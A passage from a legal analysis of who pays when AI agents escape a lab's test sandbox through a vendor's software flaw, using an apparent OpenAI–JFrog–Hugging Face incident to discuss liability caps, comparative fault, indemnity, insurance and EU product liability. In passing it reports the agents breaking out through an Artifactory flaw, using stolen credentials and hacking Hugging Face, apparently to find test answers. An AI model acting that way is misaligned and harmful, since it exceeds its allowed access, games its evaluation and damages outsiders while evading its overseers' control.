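CrowdStrike has mostly won the related lawsuits. In June 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a class action by airline passengers because federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims. The passengers appealed, and the appeal was still pending when CrowdStrike published *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, in March 2026. Like Hugging Face, the passengers had no contract with the vendor, but they lost for a reason specific to airlines. Investors lost a separate suit in January 2026 because they had not adequately alleged that executives were severely reckless about the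 truth of their statements, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). That is a different question from whether CrowdStrike tested its update.

In January 2026, a federal judge let Delta's passengers revive some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Delta could therefore have to pay its customers in full while recovering only a capped amount from its vendor. OpenAI would be in the same position if it had to compensate Hugging Face.

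Despite the cap, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses for the outage and related matters by the end of April 2026, after insurance. That is roughly 20 times the highest figure consistent with Carlinsky's prediction. Most of that money did not go to customers like Delta, but a vendor with a cap still has a financial reason to be careful.

### California's section 1668

Delta's contract had an exception to the liability cap for gross negligence. JFrog's standard terms have no such exception, and their cap applies to the extent the law allows. If OpenAI accepted those terms, it would have to rely mainly on section 1668 of California's Civil Code. Under that section, a contract can't exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for wilful injury to another's person or property, or for a violation of law.

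A cap reduces responsibility without removing it, so for years it was unclear whether section 1668 applied to caps. The state's Supreme Court settled much of this in April 2025, in a case brought by New England Country Foods, which had hired VanLaw to make a barbecue sauce that it sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England Country Foods alleged that it lost Trader Joe's as a customer because VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly. The company claimed $6 million, mostly for lost profits, which the contract excluded. A federal judge dismissed the case because the contract still allowed some other kinds of damages.

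Justice Liu (2025), in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, held for a unanimous court that section 1668 invalidates partial as well as complete limits on liability for wilful injury. He did not think the legislature meant to let companies negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". He rejected VanLaw's request for a case-by-case approach that considered the bargaining between two businesses. A customer's commercial sophistication, which counted against Delta in Georgia, would therefore not make a cap on liability for wilful injury enforceable in California.

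Other kinds of misconduct have their own rules.

| Vendor's conduct | Can the contract limit what it owes? |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract and nothing more, even if deliberate | Yes, unless the term is unconscionable |
| Ordinary negligence | Usually, between businesses |
| Gross negligence | Probably not |
| Fraud or wilful injury | No |
| Violation of a statute or regulation | Generally not |

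For ordinary negligence, California courts apply six factors from a 1963 hospital case, including whether the service is essential to the public and how much bargaining power the customer had. Business customers seldom succeed on those factors. The rule for gross negligence comes from *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), in which a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city-run camp after her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability. The court held that such a release could not cover gross negligence. That case concerned a complete release, but Liu observed that courts generally treat caps the same way.

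A customer that relies on a violation of law to get past the cap has to identify the law the vendor violated. In *CAZA Drilling v. TEG Oil & Gas* (2006), a California appeals court upheld a drilling company's limit on liability after an oil well blew out, partly because the other side could not identify a law the company had violated.

### How a customer can prove gross negligence and still lose

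Even proof of gross negligence might not get OpenAI past the cap. Liu made clear that section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, so OpenAI would first need a valid tort claim. If its loss was purely financial, the economic loss rule could leave it with only a contract claim, and the cap would then apply however careless JFrog had been. OpenAI could argue that its hacked servers count as damaged property, but it would face the same doubts as Hugging Face.

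Fraud would be a safer basis for a claim, since the duty not to lie does not come from the contract. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made a helicopter part but falsely certified that the part met the agreed specification. California's Supreme Court allowed the fraud claim despite the economic loss rule, stressing that the false certificates had exposed the helicopter maker to liability if someone was hurt. A vendor that falsely certified it had tested a sandbox would similarly expose a lab to claims by outsiders, though the court was considering injuries, not stolen data.

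The vendor must also have known that its statement was false, or at least not have believed that it was true. Liu discusses *Klein v. Asgrow Seed* (1966), where a company sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety knowing that some of it would mature late. The growers lost half a field, and an appeals court refused to limit their recovery to the price of the seed. JFrog would be in a similar position if it had described a release as secure while knowing about the flaw that let OpenAI's agents out, but nothing published so far suggests that it knew.

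A customer who claims fraud to get past the cap must show more than a breach of contract. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), an appeals court accepted that a liability limit is no defence to fraud, but rejected the fraud claim because the customer had shown only a breach of contract.

### An untested update and an undiscovered flaw

Delta's case for gross negligence is much stronger than any OpenAI could make on the public evidence. If Delta is right, the error in CrowdStrike's Falcon update would have appeared the first time anyone installed it. CrowdStrike also sent the update to millions of machines when it could have started with a few. Artifactory's flaws did not stop it from storing and delivering packages, so JFrog could have run every ordinary test without noticing them. OpenAI also could not bring a trespass claim like Delta's, because it ran Artifactory itself.

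If JFrog didn't scan its code with AI models before July, that might be ordinary negligence, but it would be hard to call it gross negligence. A vendor that reviews its code and uses older tools properly has taken some care.

Several kinds of internal evidence could change that assessment:

- An ignored report. Suppose a researcher had described the July 8 flaw to JFrog in March and nobody had looked into it. That would come close to having no care at all. If an engineer had investigated the report and wrongly judged the flaw to be minor, JFrog would have a much better defence.
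- A known flaw left unpatched. The delay matters less than what the vendor knew. Thirty-four days to fix a complicated flaw may be reasonable, while a week could be grossly negligent if the vendor knew that attackers were already using it and had a simple fix ready.
- A skipped test. A vendor that turns off its own security tests to meet a release date has recognised the risk and ignored it. That is worse than never having thought of the test.
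- Silence towards customers. A lab can disconnect a product if it knows about a flaw, even before a patch exists. A vendor that hides the flaw to protect its sales takes away that chance and may have committed fraud as well.

AI scanning will make it more common for vendors to know about flaws they haven't fixed. If a scan finds 300 flaws and the vendor can repair ten a week, the last repair comes 30 weeks later. A vendor that fixes the most dangerous flaws first has good evidence that it took care. A vendor that waits until week 30 to fix a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator would have trouble explaining the delay, especially to a customer it never warned.

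OpenAI would need JFrog's internal records to prove any of this, and it couldn't demand most of them until its case survived a motion to dismiss. Delta's case survived one with the help of a public admission, an error that sounded easy to catch, and Georgia's lenient pleading standard. A federal judge in California would expect more specific facts in the complaint.

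## Dividing the loss among lab, vendor and victim

If a court finds that both the lab and the vendor were careless, it has to decide how much the victim can collect from each, and how much they owe each other. In California the victim can usually collect all of its financial damages from either one. The company that pays can then ask the other for its share, but a liability cap in their contract may reduce the amount it recovers to little or nothing.

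### When one party's conduct excuses another

A break-in can have several causes, and each careless party is normally liable even though others contributed. California judges tell jurors this using a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*. The main exception is a superseding cause. A defendant that blames somebody else's later carelessness must prove all four points in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025):

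- The other party acted after the defendant did.
- A reasonable person would consider the other party's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary.
- The defendant had no reason to expect the other party to act wrongfully.
- The harm was of a different kind from what the defendant's own conduct could reasonably be expected to cause.

The flaw in Artifactory came too early to satisfy the first point. OpenAI might instead blame JFrog for not finding the second flaw after OpenAI reported the first on July 6, but failing to find a flaw in two days is not extraordinary.

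JFrog could make more use of this defence. OpenAI restarted its tests after JFrog had released the software, and a jury might find it extraordinary that a lab put hacking agents back behind a product the agents had just taken over. JFrog would have more trouble with the last point, because an appeals court quoted in the instruction says the defendant only needs to have been able to foresee "the general character of the event or harm". An intruder who controls a company's package store can tamper with the software in it and use that software to attack the company's customers. A package vendor should therefore expect that a flaw might lead to damage on outsiders' computers.

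JFrog might also defend itself by arguing that the agents' hacking was an intentional or criminal act, since section 1714.46 would probably not stop it from blaming them. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) allows this defence if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that "another person" was likely to take advantage of the situation. But the agents are not legal persons, and OpenAI probably did not intend the break-in. The defence also fails if the defendant's conduct was careless because such an act was likely. A security flaw is dangerous mainly because somebody may exploit it, so JFrog could hardly argue that the hacking was unforeseeable.

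A better argument for JFrog comes from *Kane v. Hartford* (1979), which the same instruction quotes. The appeals court said that a criminal act is a superseding cause unless it was a foreseeable hazard to "a member of a foreseeable class". JFrog could foresee harm to its customers, and perhaps to their customers. But the agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might have the answers to a test, and no package vendor would have predicted that.

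JFrog might not be able to use this argument against a claim that Artifactory was defectively designed. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw concrete at a truck and killed the driver, whose family blamed the design of the windshield. An appeals court held that the jury instruction on criminal acts did not make sense in that case. But the court also noted that the attacker had not picked the truck because of its windshield. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out by exploiting the flaw in Artifactory.

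### Fault percentages and joint liability

Until 1975, accident victims in California could recover nothing in a negligence suit if their own carelessness had contributed even slightly to the accident. The state's Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab*. Jurors now give each party a percentage of the blame, and the judge reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share. A victim who was 90% to blame can still recover 10% of the loss, though most other states would award that victim nothing.

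*Li* involved only one defendant. The California Supreme Court addressed cases with multiple defendants in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978). Glen Gregos, a teenager, lost the use of his legs in a motorcycle race for novices and sued the organisers. One of them, the American Motorcycle Association, blamed his parents for letting him take part and argued for several liability, under which it would owe only its own percentage of the damages.

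The court refused and kept joint and several liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim the full damages for a harm that cannot be divided. The victim can choose whom to collect from, but cannot collect the same damages twice. Justice Tobriner reasoned that a defendant with 20% of the fault has not necessarily caused only 20% of the harm. The agents' escape, for example, could not have happened without OpenAI's test and might not have happened without JFrog's flaw. Tobriner also thought that if one wrongdoer could not pay, the others should cover the shortfall rather than the victim.

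California voters limited joint liability in June 1986 by approving Proposition 51, as the California Supreme Court describes in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court*. Under the resulting statute, *Civil Code section 1431.2*, each defendant owes non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, only in proportion to its own share of fault. Defendants are still jointly liable for economic damages, meaning "objectively verifiable monetary losses".

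Almost everything Hugging Face could claim is economic, including repair costs and the loss of use of its machines. The statute lists injury to reputation as non-economic, but lost profits from customers who left would count as economic if the company could prove them. If a jury put JFrog's share of the fault at 20%, Hugging Face could therefore collect nearly all of its damages from JFrog. In the many states that have abolished or restricted joint liability, JFrog might owe only 20%.

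### Hugging Face's own lapses

OpenAI and JFrog would both try to increase Hugging Face's percentage, because that would reduce the total they have to pay. Security researchers have made some points that could help them, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected the attack but did not page staff in time, and one stolen credential gave the agents high privileges on several systems. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face itself disclosed that the agents got in through two weaknesses in how it processed datasets and spread through its systems over a weekend.

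Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. The rule of evidence that stops victims from using a lab's later improvements to prove negligence should protect Hugging Face too. OpenAI would therefore have to show that Hugging Face had reason to fix its alerts before July. A faster response would not have kept the agents out, but it might have stopped them before they copied the private code, so the slow response contributed to only part of the loss.

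The exposed credentials are weaker evidence against Hugging Face, because its users, not the company, had left them online. OpenAI's models also obtained credentials for "four accounts on four services" elsewhere. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that "the front door was left open" in some of those cases. A jury could in principle assign the account owners some of the blame. OpenAI would probably gain little by pursuing them, since a careless user may owe Hugging Face no duty and have little money.

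Comparative fault would normally apply to a negligence claim against OpenAI, so Hugging Face's own carelessness could reduce the damages OpenAI owes. Such a claim accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents, not of breaking in deliberately. If OpenAI had knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, it might be unable to rely on that carelessness. California courts have traditionally refused to reduce liability for intentional wrongs on this ground, much as a burglar doesn't owe less because the homeowner left a window open.

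In *American Motorcycle*, Tobriner took the more moderate view that a victim's carelessness was less blameworthy than a defendant's because the victim had put only itself at risk. That reasoning only partly fits Hugging Face, because the company stores code and data for many others, and weak security puts them at risk too. Hugging Face could reply that few companies were ready for an attacker that took 17,600 actions in four and a half days. But The Next Web cites researchers who said the agents' techniques were old and that a quieter human attacker would have been harder to catch.

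A jury would probably still give Hugging Face a fairly small share of the loss. The company detected and stopped the intrusion within days, while OpenAI had seen trouble in its own systems for weeks. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, though she was speaking about AI harms in general.

### Recovering a share from the other wrongdoer

A defendant that pays more than its share has two ways to recover the excess. The first is contribution, under sections 875 to 880 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It requires a joint judgment against the defendants and divides that judgment equally among them, whatever their percentages of fault. A defendant that intentionally injured the victim cannot seek contribution.

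The second is equitable indemnity, a doctrine developed by judges. Before *American Motorcycle*, a defendant could shift all of the loss or none of it to a more blameworthy party. The court created partial indemnity, which divides the loss according to fault, and allowed the association to bring Gregos's parents into the case although he had not sued them. OpenAI could likewise bring in JFrog if Hugging Face sued only OpenAI.

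The choice between the two can matter a good deal. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, another 1978 case, a broken shopping cart injured a customer's foot. The jury put 80% of the fault on the supermarket and 20% on the cart's maker, but the trial judge made each pay half. The California Supreme Court held that each should pay its percentage, even though the maker was strictly liable and the supermarket had been negligent. A court could therefore divide a loss the same way between a negligent lab and a vendor that had sold a defective product.

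A defendant seeking indemnity from another party can recover no more than the victim could have recovered from that party, which could hurt OpenAI badly. The California Supreme Court applied this limit in *Western Steamship Lines, Inc. v. San Pedro Peninsula Hospital* (1994), on the principle that "there can be no indemnity without liability". A cruise ship worker had fallen ill on the job and suffered brain damage after a mistake in hospital. The cruise line settled for $6 million, a jury later found the hospital 30% at fault, and the trial judge ordered the hospital to pay $1.8 million. The Supreme Court reversed because a statute capped what the worker could have recovered from the hospital for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the same cap applied to the cruise line.

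OpenAI could therefore recover from JFrog only if Hugging Face could have recovered from JFrog itself. If JFrog had no duty to Hugging Face, OpenAI's indemnity claim would fail however badly JFrog had written the code. The economic loss rule might also block the claim. That rule would often protect OpenAI from Hugging Face as well, but not if Hugging Face won under the computer-access statute. OpenAI would then owe damages of a kind JFrog never owed Hugging Face, and would probably have to pay them alone.

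### Whether the contract also limits indemnity

*Philippine Airlines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1987), a California Court of Appeal decision, suggests that OpenAI could not use equitable indemnity to avoid the liability cap in its contract, even though the doctrine comes from judges and not from the parties' agreement. The crew of a DC-10 had abandoned a take-off in August 1977, apparently injuring passengers, some of whom sued the airline. The airline sought indemnity from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, whose contract limited its liability to repairing or replacing defective parts. The court held that this limit barred the claim. The airline was not injured itself and had lost only money, and it had agreed to bear that kind of loss.

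OpenAI could argue that JFrog's contract is worded differently from McDonnell Douglas's. California courts require express wording before a liability limit covers active negligence, as they do for indemnities. McDonnell Douglas's contract mentioned negligence, and the airline had also waived "all other remedies". JFrog's exclusion of consequential loss covers claims in tort, but OpenAI could argue that sharing a victim's damages is a separate duty and not a consequential loss. The airline made a similar argument and lost. Even if OpenAI succeeded, the cap of one year's fees would probably still apply.

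The airline also argued that these limits weaken a manufacturer's incentive to build safe aircraft. The court called that danger "largely illusory" because injured passengers could still sue the manufacturer and federal regulators supervised it. That reasoning is much less convincing for JFrog, because strangers rarely win lawsuits against software makers and no federal agency certifies a package store before companies can use it. If the cap also stopped OpenAI from recovering damages, JFrog might pay almost nothing for a careless mistake.

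This is a good argument for changing the law, but it probably would not persuade a California judge to ignore the contract. Courts there have long enforced limits on liability in contracts between businesses. In *Delta Air Lines v. Douglas Aircraft* (1965), the California Court of Appeal reversed an award to Delta for damage to a new $2.25 million DC-7 because Delta had agreed to limit Douglas's liability. The court reasoned that Douglas would have charged more for the plane without that limit.

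### How a settlement changes the claims

Most lawsuits settle, and one defendant's settlement can end the other defendant's claim against it for a share of the damages. If JFrog settled with Hugging Face and a judge found that it had done so in good faith, OpenAI could no longer seek contribution or equitable indemnity from JFrog. In return, Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI would fall by the amount JFrog paid. This rule is in section 877.6 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, and the California Supreme Court discusses it in *Far West Financial v. D & S* (1988). The rule exists because a defendant is unlikely to settle if the other defendants can still pursue it, as the court explained in *Bay Development v. Superior Court* (1990). The rule does not cancel an indemnity that the vendor expressly promised in a contract.

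The settling party need not pay its exact share. Judges ask whether the payment falls within a reasonable range and consider the party's finances, its insurance and any sign of collusion. If a judge finds that a settlement was not in good faith, the other defendants still get credit for the payment and can seek contribution for anything they pay above their own shares. *Daily Blast August 23, 2012*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, describes this result in its summary of a California Supreme Court decision from that month.

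If OpenAI settled first, it could still pursue JFrog, as the cruise line pursued the hospital in *Western Steamship*. But the hospital had taken no part in the cruise line's settlement, so the cruise line had to prove what Lennon's injuries were worth. A finding that the hospital was 30% at fault did not establish the total to be divided. OpenAI should therefore tell JFrog about any settlement talks and get an itemised list of Hugging Face's losses. If it just agreed to Delangue's request for $100 million worth of computing power, it would struggle to show that much of that sum was compensation for the break-in.

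### A $10 million loss

In an invented example, a break-in costs a victim $10 million, all of it economic loss that the law compensates. A jury puts 70% of the fault on the lab, 20% on the vendor and 10% on the victim. The vendor also owed the victim a duty of care, so the lab can seek indemnity.

1. The judge deducts the victim's 10%, which leaves damages of $9 million.
2. The victim collects the whole $9 million from the lab, because liability is joint.
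3. The lab seeks equitable indemnity and recovers $2 million from the vendor. It has now paid $7 million, which matches its 70%. If the $9 million had been divided equally under the contribution statute, the vendor would have owed $4.5 million.
4. Now suppose the contract caps the vendor's liability to the lab at $1 million. The lab recovers only that amount and bears $8 million. If the contract also excludes this kind of loss altogether, the lab bears all $9 million.
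5. Finally, suppose the vendor is insolvent and has no insurance. The lab again bears $9 million, whatever the contract provides.

The table compares these results with two others. In one, the vendor settles with the victim for $1.5 million before trial. In the other, the vendor is insolvent and the case is in a state that has only several liability.

| Situation | Victim bears | Lab bears | Vendor bears |
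|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, everyone can pay | $1 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| Vendor settles early | $1 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $1 million cap | $1 million | $8 million | $1 million |
| Contract bars the lab's claim | $1 million | $9 million | $0 |
| Vendor insolvent, California | $1 million | $9 million | $0 |
| Vendor insolvent, several liability only | $3 million | $7 million | $0 |

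The settlement row depends on the order of the deductions. California courts generally deduct the victim's percentage first and the settlement second, which leaves the lab owing $7.5 million. In *Lemos v. Eichel* (1978), a California Court of Appeal case, the trial judge had deducted the settlement first. That order would leave the lab owing 90% of $8.5 million, or $7.65 million.

The cap does not affect the victim, which never agreed to it. But the victim's choice of whom to collect from could matter a great deal to the lab and the vendor. If it collected the whole $9 million from the vendor, the vendor would want $7 million back from the lab. Under terms like JFrog's, the customer and the vendor both give up claims for consequential loss, so the clause that usually protects the vendor might block its claim. A vendor with 20% of the fault could then bear 90% of the loss. Vendors that insist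 on mutual exclusions may not have considered this.

If the vendor is insolvent but another defendant besides the lab is solvent, the lab does not have to cover the vendor's whole share. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), the California Court of Appeal held that solvent wrongdoers should divide the shortfall in proportion to their fault. Under *Lyly & Sons Trucking Co. v. State of California*, decided the same year, the party that had paid the victim likewise did not have to cover the whole shortfall alone. If the lab in the example were 60% at fault and an outside testing firm 10%, the lab would bear about $1.71 million of the vendor's $2 million share and the testing firm about $290,000.

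Harry Zavos, in an article on *American Motorcycle*, argues that a careless victim should share the shortfall too. In the original example, the lab and the victim would split the $2 million seven to one, so the victim would lose another $250,000. His proposal is consistent with comparative fault, and it would cost a blameless victim nothing. But it would give the lab another reason to exaggerate the victim's lapses, and the victim has even less control than the lab over the choice of vendor.

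### Which insurance policies might pay

A vendor's insolvency matters less if the vendor has liability insurance, because California lets a victim with a judgment against the vendor collect from the insurer even if the vendor is bankrupt. Several types of policy might cover part of the loss, but none of the three companies has published the terms of its insurance.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Main difficulty |
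|---|---|---|
| Victim's cyber policy | Investigation, recovery, lost business | Whether an AI agent counts as an attacker |
| Lab's cyber policy | Outsiders' claims over a failure of the lab's security | Whether an escape from the lab's own test counts as such a failure |
| Lab's general liability policy | Injuries and damaged property | Electronic data usually does not count as property |
| Vendor's professional liability policy | Claims over faulty software | Exclusions for AI |

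The victim's cyber policy fits the loss best. These policies cover forensic investigations, system recovery and interrupted business (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording because traditional definitions of an attacker may not fit autonomous AI. The intrusion at Hugging Face should meet most definitions, since outsiders' software entered its servers without permission. OpenAI's coverage would be less certain, because it had deliberately set its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

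Proving that OpenAI had acted knowingly could make it harder for Hugging Face to collect from OpenAI's insurer, because California law does not let an insurer cover a company's own wilful acts. A victim could take that risk when suing a large lab, but if the lab is small and has few assets, the victim might do better to prove only negligence and collect from the insurer.

### AI exclusions introduced in 2026

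Insurers used to pay for AI-related losses under ordinary policies because the policies did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Alan Lyons, 2026) says this is changing, much as insurers began excluding hacking losses from general policies about 20 years ago. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, including models that can produce code, so they would probably apply to harm from OpenAI's agents.

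There are three versions, as Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

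The exclusions may change little in a lab's general liability policy for a break-in like the one in July, because standard forms already don't count electronic data as tangible property. They would matter much more if an escaped model damaged a power station or injured a hospital patient.

The AI exclusions could leave vendors without cover they expected to have. Courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse to cover harm from a human programmer's mistake because an AI agent later exploited it. Even a package vendor that had never built or used an AI model could lose its cover this way. The vendor would argue that the harm arose from the coding mistake, and no court appears to have settled the question. Before its next renewal, a vendor should ask for an exception for AI attacks carried out by others.

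It is not clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that insurers were filing to use them but that how widely they were adopted might not be known until policies came up for renewal. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Insurers have a reasonable motive because AI can turn one error into thousands of claims at once, as Lyons points out, and they have little past data for setting a price.

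### When an insurer sues

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation. In the $10 million example, suppose the lab's insurer pays $5 million of the $9 million in damages and the lab pays the rest. The insurer can then pursue the vendor's $2 million share, but a $1 million cap in the lab's contract would limit the insurer too.

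*Tokio Marine & Fire Insurance v. McDonnell Douglas* arose from the crash of a Japan Air Lines plane near Moscow in November 1972. Insurers with subrogation rights sued the manufacturer for the cost of the aircraft. A federal appeals court upheld the liability limit in the manufacturer's contract, according to the later *Philippine Airlines* decision. An insurer that covers AI labs therefore has good reason to read their vendor contracts before setting a premium.

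Some contracts go further and waive subrogation, so the insurer cannot pursue the other party at all. Policies commonly allow such a waiver if the policyholder agrees to it before the loss. In the example with no cap, the waiver would cost the lab's insurer up to $2 million, but it would cost nothing if the contract already barred the lab's claim. A lab with a strong indemnity from its vendor has particular reason to be careful about signing a waiver, because the two clauses could conflict.

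The lab's contract with the vendor does not bind the victim's insurer. If Hugging Face has a cyber policy, its insurer could sue OpenAI or JFrog in the company's place, but its claim would have the same weaknesses as one by Hugging Face itself. The insurer's payment to Hugging Face would not reduce any damages OpenAI owed. Delangue may prefer a friendly arrangement with OpenAI, but Hugging Face could lose its cover if it released OpenAI from liability without the insurer's consent.

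## European and British rules on defective software

European Union legislation treats software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. From December 9, 2026, a vendor in the EU can be liable for a dangerous security flaw even if it wrote and tested its code carefully. But only individuals can claim for their losses under the new rules, so a hacked company like Hugging Face could not recover anything.

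### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which each member state has to write into its own legislation, replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It defines products to include software, whether customers install it on their own machines or use it through the cloud. A maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not at fault. The rules do not cover bare source code, or free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

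The new EU directive's rules apply to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. In the original text, the date was December 9, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake in May.

The copy of Artifactory that OpenAI was running in July is therefore too old to fall under the new rules. It is less clear when copies already in use will come under them. An update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product, but a routine security fix does not. A customer that installed Artifactory in 2025 and has only patched it since may stay under the old rules for years.

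### When a security flaw counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and any reasonably foreseeable use, and a vulnerability can be enough to make a product defective. A warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, so JFrog could not rely only on a line in its manual telling customers not to use Artifactory as a security barrier.

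For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed at that purpose. If a model escaped, this rule would count against a sandbox vendor but probably not against the vendor of a package cache.

JFrog has released many fixes since July, but releasing an update does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This rule is sensible because vendors would otherwise have a reason to delay repairs.

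### Several makers and one escape

Suppose a sandbox vendor builds another company's package cache into its product. A flaw in the cache lets a model escape, and the model disrupts a hospital and injures a patient. The patient could claim the full loss from either vendor, because both are jointly liable. The cache vendor would have a defence if the cache worked properly and the fault lay in how the sandbox vendor had designed the combination, for example by giving every workload the same credential.

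The cache vendor could not reduce its payment to the patient by blaming the lab. Under the directive, the patient's own carelessness can reduce the damages, but a third party's act cannot if the defect also contributed to the harm. The European Union gives the exploitation of a security vulnerability as an example of such an act. In California, by contrast, JFrog could argue that OpenAI's restart of the tests was a superseding cause.

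A contract also cannot limit what a maker owes to an injured person. But the directive leaves claims between companies mostly to national law, so a liability cap between the two vendors could still limit what the sandbox vendor recovers from the cache vendor after paying the patient. A small software company can also agree in advance with a manufacturer using its code that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it, though JFrog is much too big to qualify.

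### Help with proving the claim

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply. Courts must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
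- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect or causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions.

Disclosure could matter most in a case about an unknown flaw, since only the vendor knows how it tested the product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that messages with their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A victim could therefore obtain an in-house lawyer's note about an unpatched flaw, although courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

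### The defence that nobody could have found the flaw

A maker can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the maker knew or what other vendors usually did. JFrog's point about ordinary testing would therefore help the company much less than in an American negligence case.

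This knowledge can be judged at a date after the sale, because a maker that can still send updates is treated as keeping control of the product. Better AI models might have made a flaw that nobody could have found in 2024 discoverable by July 2026. JFrog could reply that it had no access to OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but that would help only if public models could not have found the flaw.

A German case under the old directive suggests that courts may read the defence even more narrowly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that a bottler could not rely on the defence after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child, because everyone knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if nobody could have found this particular one. Everyone also knows that complex software contains undiscovered security flaws. A court might still distinguish a coding mistake from a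 cracked bottle, since the mistake is in every copy.

Countries can also remove the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products.

### Which countries have changed their laws

All 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Few had finished as of August, according to Reed Smith.

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
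|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament held its first reading on March 4, with the law due to take effect on the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Austria was later, as its government consulted on a draft until November 12 and had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

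Victims can be worse off if a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law. EU law generally does not let one private party enforce a directive directly against another, so someone suing a vendor would have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite it. The victim might instead have a claim against the government for missing the deadline.

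The national laws are supposed to be nearly identical, but the Finnish and Swedish drafts seem to make it easier for victims to show that a claim is excessively difficult to prove. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### What a hacked company cannot claim

The directive protects individuals, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves.

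The table applies these rules to an invented case, in which a model escapes through a defective product and attacks computers across Europe.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury when a hospital's systems fail | Yes |
| Family photos deleted from a private laptop | Yes, for the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup exists |
| Physical damage to a freelancer's laptop used for work and home | Yes |
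| Client files deleted from that laptop | No |
| A company's cost of rebuilding its servers | No |
| Private code copied from a company | No |

If the patient's injury cost €400,000 and the hospital spent €3 million on repairs, the directive would cover only the €400,000. A health insurer that had paid for the patient's treatment could take over that part of the claim, so some companies can benefit indirectly. Hugging Face could not, because all its known losses fall in the last two rows of the table. It would have to sue under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

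Excluding companies is defensible for a law meant to protect consumers, since businesses can insure themselves and negotiate contracts. It makes less sense when a stranger's model escapes and hacks a company, because the company had nobody to negotiate with. The exclusion also gives vendors little reason under this directive to prevent attacks that harm only businesses.

### Whether an unreleased model is on the market

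The directive expressly treats AI systems as software, and a company that develops a product for its own use can count as the manufacturer. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

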